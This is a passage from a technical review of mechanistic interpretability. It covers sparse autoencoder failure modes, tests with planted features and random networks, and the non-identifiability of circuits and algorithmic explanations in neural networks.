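L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction, and the penalty on the latents pushes most of them to zero. Newer designs control the number of active latents in other ways. TopK keeps only the k largest latents on each input, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka autoencoder reconstructs each activation several times, each time using a larger portion of its dictionary.

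Sparse autoencoders are a correlational method, because their training loss depends only on the activations and not on what later layers do with them. In the four-unit network from the first section, the activations are always (a, a, a, b). An autoencoder with two latents would learn the direction (1, 1, 1, 0) for a and (0, 0, 0, 1) for b. The first direction includes the idle copy h₃, and the second represents b, which the network never uses. Researchers can intervene on a learned feature, but the autoencoder's training doesn't ensure that this will have any effect. In the MIB benchmark, selected autoencoder features located variables less well than directions trained on the results of swaps.

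### How two features become one

A dictionary can be wrong even as a description of the activations. Suppose a network's "animal" feature has the direction (1, 0) and its "dog" feature has the direction (0, 1). Every dog is an animal, so a text about a dog gives the activation (1, 1), and a text about any other animal gives (1, 0).

With the true directions, the autoencoder needs two latents for a dog, each equal to 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ. It could instead learn (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). A dog then needs only one latent, equal to 1.41, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favours the wrong dictionary. A simple encoder can produce these latents:

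z₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z₂ = ReLU(1.41x₂)

The latent z₁ now activates on animals other than dogs. Someone who labelled it "animal" after looking at examples would wrongly expect it to activate on dogs too. Researchers call this absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

Features can also merge if the dictionary is too small. Suppose two features are active together on 80% of inputs and each is active alone on 10%, and the autoencoder has a single latent and no bias terms. The merged direction (0.71, 0.71) captures 94% of the activations' total squared length, while either true direction captures only 50%. The autoencoder therefore reconstructs the activations best with a direction that matches neither feature.

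### Recovering planted features

Researchers can measure such errors by generating the activations themselves. They choose the feature directions, randomly select which features are active on each input, and add the active features together. After training an autoencoder on the sums, they compare its directions with the true ones, usually by cosine similarity. The features' values and directions are known, but there is no planted circuit because no network takes the activations as input.

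Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the right number of latents and the right target for how many should be active. They measured reconstruction by explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the activations)

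When all the features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, despite an explained variance of about 0.67. BatchTopK's dictionary had a close match (similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so interference doesn't explain why the other designs failed.

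In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Because the frequencies vary so widely, the most common 43% of features account for almost 99% of the variance. Rare features are easy to miss because learning them barely improves the reconstruction.

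Real features are probably not independent, so for *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 correlated features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if its parent is. On average, 34 features are active at once. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this benchmark. The table shows each planted feature's similarity to its closest learned direction, averaged over all planted features.

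| Design | Explained variance, 20 latents active | Similarity | Explained variance, 100 latents active | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

For comparison, a planted feature's similarity to its nearest neighbour among the other planted features averages about 0.15. Explained variance greatly overstated recovery, though it ranked the designs in nearly the right order.

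In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own tests, better reconstruction didn't mean better recovery of the planted features. Matryoshka autoencoders matched the features best despite their poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but poor recovery. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit's reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse, apparently because it was exploiting the overlaps between features. The two studies got different results for Matryoshka autoencoders, perhaps because they used different hyperparameters and different rules for matching directions.

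Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also checked whether each latent was active on the same inputs as its feature. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a latent's activations that occur when the feature is present with the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent is active. The best autoencoders reached about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the same data averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so the information needed to detect those features was present in linear form. Unlike the autoencoders, the probes were trained with labels.

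These autoencoders had only 4,096 latents for the 16,384 features, which encourages merging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this mismatch because they expect language models to have more features than any autoencoder has latents. They conclude that the bottleneck is the autoencoders rather than the idea that features are directions. This is fair for the synthetic data, where features are directions by construction, but it leaves open whether language models have such features.

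Autoencoders recover planted features much better when very few are active at once. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a modified training algorithm recovered nearly all of 4,096 independent features in 128 dimensions, with three active in each sample. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues from theory and synthetic data that full recovery generally fails unless the true features are extremely sparse. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns against treating these recovery percentages as estimates of one common rate, since they depend on how the researchers generated the data and matched learned directions to planted ones.

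### Scores without an answer key

The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used planted features to check some of these scores. One score takes a deliberately biased probe, such as one trained on data in which every doctor is male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher deletes the latents most associated with gender. When the test deleted many latents, autoencoders tended to score worse the better they had recovered the planted features. A related score measures whether deleting latents damages only the intended probe. For autoencoders trained on a real language model, this score fell with more training. The most reliable score came from small probes that read a few latents, tested on 113 datasets, but even with this score it was hard to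 distinguish variants of one design.

Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an autoencoder scores when part of it is random. They froze either the decoder's directions or the encoder's weights at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, they let each decoder direction move, but kept its similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing is the accuracy of a probe that reads a single latent (guessing gives 0.5). Editing measures whether swapping latents can change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

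| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across the models and designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Their claim that the baselines match full training is too strong, and it depends on picking the best baseline for each score.

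The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A random direction in a space of 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of 0.02. Raising the required similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95 limits the similarity to a real feature to about 0.31, but it lowered the editing score only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. The scores therefore respond to learned directions, but so weakly that a good score is poor evidence that the directions are right.

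### Features in untrained transformers

Another common score measures how easy the latents are to describe. A language model describes a latent from passages that activate it, and then a model uses the description to predict where the latent will be active. Planted features can't test this score, because they have no meaning in words.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested these metrics on networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In the largest model, descriptions of latents from the random networks were about as accurate as those from the trained one. The gap was wider in smaller models. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each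 time a token appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the words fed into the network are already in superposition, and random layers preserve it. Multiplying an activation by a weight matrix W gives

Wx = Σ aⱼ(Wfⱼ)

which has the same strengths aⱼ as before and merely new directions. The other is that random layers make activations sparser. When the researchers passed structureless random data through a small random MLP, autoencoders could reconstruct the output almost as sparsely as they could when the input really was in superposition. The study doesn't settle which effect matters more in transformers.

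In later layers, the latents in the trained models did respond to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few. A latent that is active only on the word "Paris" is easy to describe accurately, but the description doesn't show anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues leave open whether autoencoders find more in trained models, but they argue that an average score can't show it, and they recommend random networks as a routine control. They also mention an earlier study of chess models, where autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. This may be because useful chess concepts are less obvious in the input than words are in a text.

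### A perfect score on compiled transformers

Sparse autoencoders have a much better result as circuit finders. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, look for attention heads that behave differently when a model needs a circuit:

1. Collect prompts that need the circuit, and similar ones that don't. For the "Mary and John" task, the second set introduces a third name, so there is no right answer.
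2. Train an autoencoder on the heads' outputs, usually from only ten prompts.
3. For each head on each prompt, note which latent is largest. This is the head's code.
4. Count the codes that each head produces only on prompts that need the circuit, and rank the heads by this count.

The method takes seconds and requires no ablation. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.85 for "Mary and John" and 0.83 for choosing a later year, measured against the circuits researchers found by hand in GPT-2 small. ACDC scored 0.78 and 0.77 when it used activations from other prompts and a margin-based measure. But the autoencoder may contribute little to the method's accuracy, because measuring how much each head's average output differed between the two sets of prompts reached about 0.80 to 0.85 on both tasks with 500 prompts.

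The method scored a perfect 1.0 on four compiled transformers, which reverse a list, sort it, sort it by frequency, and compute a fraction. This test was too easy, because O'Neill and Bui used the known circuit to make the negative examples. A compiled transformer does only one task, so no prompt can switch its circuit off, and they altered the activations instead. They looked up which query, key and value matrices the compiler had filled in, set the vectors from those matrices to zero, and added random noise to the vectors from the empty ones. Working parts therefore varied on the positive examples and were always zero on the negative ones, while idle parts did the reverse.

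O'Neill and Bui acknowledge that altering the activations directly made the task fairly simple. Even without those alterations, a rule that selected every vector with a non-zero value should also score 1.0, because an empty matrix always outputs zero. The test also didn't involve superposition, since the compiler gives each variable its own dimensions.

A harder test would use trained networks with planted circuits, and ordinary prompts for both sets. The networks would also need idle parts that vary with the task, like h₃ in the four-unit network, because the method never intervenes.

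## Random networks and rival explanations of one network

Sparse autoencoders can give plausible results on a transformer with random weights, and so can probes, attribution maps and searches for an algorithm. Random networks are useful for testing these methods because they have learned nothing, so any explanation based on a learned ability is wrong.

### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain scan. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the scan where the signal significantly predicted the emotional situations. This analysis tests many places separately, so some pass by chance. With 10,000 places and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about ten would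 pass even if there were no real effect anywhere. The researchers argued that the analysis has to correct for the number of tests.

Méloux and colleagues found something similar in BERT, an early transformer language model, with random weights. They ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several principal components of these averages correlated significantly with whether the review was positive or negative, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

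The correlations could be flukes like the salmon's, but the probe's success probably isn't, because a random network's activations contain a lot of information about its input, while the dead salmon's brain contained none about the photographs. Suppose every word has a random vector of length 1 in BERT's 768 dimensions, and a 20-word sentence is represented by the average of its word vectors. If the sentence contains "awful", the average has a dot product of about 1/20, or 0.05, with the vector for "awful". The other words typically add or subtract only about 0.008. A probe can therefore detect the word, which is a good clue to a bad review. Random layers scramble these vectors without necessarily destroying the information. The probe's success shows that sentiment can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network has learned to represent it.

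### Comparison with random networks

Méloux and colleagues propose running the same method on many randomised copies of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

The score can be a probe's accuracy, a circuit's faithfulness, or the match between attributions and measured effects. The test was tried on three probing tasks, with 20 random copies for each. On sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. On parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a probe on a small Pythia model. The random copies in this task kept the trained word vectors, which contained some geographical information, and had random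 weights only in the later layers. The trained model's final layers still did significantly better than these copies.

The sentiment result is weak evidence that training added nothing. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer's result becomes non-significant if even one copy does as well as the trained network. The trained network's advantage over the copies also grew in the later layers. The salmon study showed the need to correct for multiple tests, but a standard correction for BERT's 12 layers would require at least 239 copies.

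Méloux and colleagues also mention shuffling the sentiment labels as a comparison, but this tests only whether sentiment is decodable, and the random BERT could pass that test. Comparing against random weights tests whether training made sentiment more decodable. Neither comparison shows whether the network uses the information, and Méloux and colleagues call the removal of dead-salmon results "a very low bar".

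Attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to a network's output, had a similar test much earlier. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed that some of these maps still look plausible after the network's weights are randomised. A method whose maps hardly depend on the weights can't explain what the network learned. But passing the test is only weak evidence that a method works, because a method that drew random noise would also pass. A plausible map of a random network can still be accurate, because random filters can respond strongly to edges, and a map of what affects the output may then trace an object's outline. If only the last layers are randomised, the learned features in earlier layers should still influence the map.

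### Every explanation of a small network

A comparison with random networks can expose an explanation that would fit almost anything. It doesn't show that only one explanation fits the trained network. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence fits it and no rival. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if different values of its parameters always predict different data:

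θ ≠ θ′ implies P(data | θ) ≠ P(data | θ′)

Circuits easily fail this requirement. In the four-unit OR network, any subset of units containing h₁ or h₂ reproduces the output perfectly when the other units are set to zero, so 12 of the 16 possible subsets work. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between h₁ alone and h₂ alone.

Méloux and colleagues extend the definition to interpretability. The error of an explanation e is

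L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that e predicts)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if no other explanation of the permitted kind has an equally low error. This depends on the questions as well as on the network. For instance, only questions about interventions can separate the OR, AND and averaging versions of the four-unit network. Similarly, the effect of patching one attention head is identifiable because a researcher can measure it, but the claim that the mechanism is located in that head may not be.

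*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, an earlier paper from largely the same group, tested identifiability on networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. The researchers searched for explanations in two ways.

Starting from circuits, the researchers ran every possible sub-network by itself and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then went through each circuit layer by layer and listed every logic gate that fitted each neuron's activations. Starting from algorithms, they wrote out formulas for XOR, assigned the intermediate steps to neurons in every possible way, and checked whether swapping the neurons' activations always had the effect the formula predicted. The paper gives results for two examples.

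| | Main example | Example in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 | 59 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Formulas tested | 2 | 56 |
| Formulas that passed every swap | 2 | 4 |
| Ways to place those formulas in the network | 159 | 12 |

There are so many interpretations partly because each neuron must be treated as a gate with two values. In one circuit from the appendix, a neuron's output is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. Counting everything above −0.003 as "on" makes the neuron a NAND gate, which is off only when both inputs are 1. Counting everything above 0.321 as "on" makes it a NOR gate, which is on only when both are 0. An explanation that allowed for the neuron's three output levels would avoid the choice between NAND and NOR.

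Other interpretations differ only for combinations of values that never occur. A neuron in the next layer receives the NAND and NOR values, and the paper lists it both as an OR gate and as a gate that copies NAND. The two descriptions give different outputs only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which no input can produce. An intervention that forces that combination might show which description is right.

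The 4 formulas out of 56 are also less varied than they seem. One is

¬(A ∧ B) ∧ (A ∨ B)

or "not both, and at least one". Another is the same formula with the opposite values counted as 1, and the other two add a redundant check. The familiar alternative, "A without B, or B without A", isn't among the four. The swaps therefore narrowed the algorithm down to essentially one idea, although either of two neurons could carry the "at least one" step. They also appear to settle the NAND or NOR question above, since that neuron carries OR or its opposite in every formula that passed. So the evidence that the network has no unique circuit is stronger than the evidence that it has no unique algorithm.

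Among networks that learned various logic gates, larger ones had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to place an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The circuit counts are too low because the researchers skipped any circuit that kept more than 70% of the network. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

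### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The formula search matched each step of an algorithm to neurons. Distributed alignment search also allows rotations, so a variable can lie along any direction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* examines what happens if researchers may use any reversible map φ. To swap a variable V, they apply φ to the base and source activations, replace the entries that hold V, and map the result back:

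h′ = φ⁻¹( φ(h_base), with the entries for V taken from φ(h_source) )

The paper proves that a map with perfect interchange intervention accuracy exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
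- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network and the algorithm give the same answers.

Informally, if every input produces a different activation, the activation identifies the input. The map φ can then rewrite the activation as two parts, the algorithm's variable and everything else about the input. A swap often creates a combination of parts that no real input produces. Nothing restricts where φ⁻¹ sends such combinations, so it can send each one to an activation that produces the algorithm's answer.

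An example adapted from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a network with four input bits, grouped into two pairs. The answer is 1 if the bits match within both pairs or within neither. One hidden unit, D₁, records whether the first pair matches but has no outgoing connections. Another, D₂, computes the answer from all four bits in one step, and the output copies it. The proposed algorithm first computes whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second does (B₂), then answers 1 if B₁ = B₂.

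The map sets B₁ equal to D₁, and sets B₂ to 1 if D₁ = D₂ and to 0 otherwise. Suppose both pairs match in the base input, so all four values are 1, and the first pair doesn't match in the source input. Swapping B₁ gives B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1, so the algorithm answers 0. Mapping back gives D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 0, so the network outputs 0 too. The network passes every test of this kind even though it never uses D₁ and has no unit for the second pair. The swap leaves B₂ unchanged but overwrites D₂, which is the network's answer.

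The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, but in experiments training often found one. On a version of the matching task, a small network with random weights reached over 80% accuracy with the most flexible map. On the "Mary and John" task, flexible maps reached perfect accuracy on random Pythia models of every size tested, although a random model can't do the task and so doesn't meet the theorem's last condition. But the maps had only learned to handle particular names, since accuracy was low in a separate experiment that used different names in the training and test prompts.

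The paper points out that the problem doesn't arise if researchers allow only linear maps. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance as training progressed, while a flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. The restriction makes the test informative again, but it assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and a linear search can miss any that it doesn't. Philosophers met a similar problem decades earlier, when they asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. If any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost anything can count as a computer. Geiger and colleagues argue that the best way to approach such questions is through generalisation and prediction, and the failure on new names illustrates why.

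Linearity isn't a complete safeguard either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding to an ordinary language model a neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. The model also has a direction that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose the neuron is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the verb direction is −½ for singular and ½ for plural. "The man next to the counter" then has the values (−1, −½), and the same phrase with "woman" has (1, −½). Replacing the "man" phrase's component along the line halfway between the two axes with the "woman" phrase's component adds 1 to both values. This gives (0, ½), so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". Gender appears to control the verb, though the original model makes no such connection.

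This resembles the illusion Makelov and colleagues described. Their example used a unit that is inactive on every real input, but the verb direction is always active, so a check for unusual activity may miss it. Sutter and colleagues report finding such features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

### Different circuits from the same model

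Large models are impossible to search exhaustively, but researchers can run a circuit search several times and compare the results. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with ACDC on five Pythia models, using a task in which the model repeats a sequence of random words. For each model, they drew three samples from each of five word sets, four ranging from rare to common and one mixed, which gave 75 circuits in total.

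The circuits differed a lot, but the choice of words explained little of the difference. In the largest model, two circuits from the same set of words shared an average of 38.5% of the edges found in either, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different sets. In the smallest model, the figures were 79.5% and 76.3%. Only 1–2% of the edges that seemed specific to one set appeared in all three of its samples.

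Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the edges specific to one set helped mainly on that set. They added these edges to the ones that all the sets shared. The gain in accuracy on the other sets was 81–97% of the gain on the set that the edges came from. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most of the sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that the circuits are interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

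To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They confirmed by ablation that the two rules relied on different parts of the model. The tests detected differences in both the structure and the function of these circuits. This makes the main result much more convincing, although the search would miss differences in which token positions a circuit uses. The circuits did not all work equally well on other words. In the largest model, circuits from the two sets of rarer words were 92.1% accurate on the more common words, but circuits from the common words were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

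Changing the form of a prompt can matter more than changing its words. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) ran EAP-IG on several variants of the same task and found that a circuit from one variant often failed on another. In all three models tested, neither circuit worked on the other variant for some pairs of variants of the "Mary and John" task. The paper interprets this as strong evidence that the variants use different mechanisms. The circuits could also have failed because each search missed edges that the other variant needs, since EAP-IG missed half of the planted edges in InterpBench. Planting one mechanism and searching for it with several variants would show how often the search makes one mechanism look like several.

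Overlap between circuits is a poor guide because it depends on what researchers compare. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two models' circuits shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance, but their top ten attention heads overlapped heavily. Many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule for breaking ties can pick the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap between heads fell sharply.

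High overlap between the circuits for two tasks doesn't show that the tasks share an algorithm. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and school science questions, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to their task. Some components may be necessary for everything the model does.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also proves that, under mild assumptions, a task has several faithful circuits that share few edges. Under these assumptions, each edge contributes separately to the output, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. Thirty edges have over a billion subsets. If each edge contributes between 0 and 1, every total lies between 0 and 30, so on average about 36,000 subsets have the same total to the nearest thousandth. Circuits with nearly equal totals give the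 same answer as long as the model's preferred answer is well ahead of the others. Their agreement may be a coincidence rather than a sign that each subset is a mechanism. Testing on more varied prompts should eliminate many of these coincidences.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Whether rival explanations are a problem depends on what someone wants to do. In the OR network, a circuit containing only h₁ is enough to predict the output, but someone who wants to stop the network from outputting a also needs to know about h₂.

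*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares rival explanations of a network to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics. The two formulations describe the world in different terms but predict the same results, so physicists use whichever is more convenient. Rival explanations of a network are usually more of a problem, because they have only been shown to agree on the experiments run so far. When two explanations fit, the most useful step is to find an intervention for which they predict different results, such as zeroing h₁ at a = 1 to tell OR from AND. Preferring the simpler explanation is less reliable, and in the XOR networks it wasn't enough to single out one.

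Méloux and colleagues accept that no single explanation is right for every purpose. But they argue that finding the best explanation is an objective problem once researchers have fixed their questions, the kind of explanation they will accept and the measure of error. They want methods to report how wide a range of explanations fits the evidence, much as a clinical trial reports a confidence interval.

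Researchers may also be able to tell whether two networks work the same way without first explaining either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* makes variants of each network by changing parts outside its circuit, then checks whether a variant's activations resemble those of its own original more than those of the other network. The two networks get a score of 1 if this happens only half the time, and 0 if it always happens.

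The paper tested this on six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 trained networks for each. The four algorithms that sort the list scored an average of 0.43 among themselves, but only 0.01 with the two that count. On the "Mary and John" task, the average was at least 0.73 within each of two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, but only 0.13 between them. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. But it is weaker evidence than the test with known algorithms, because models in one family also share a design and training data, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use.
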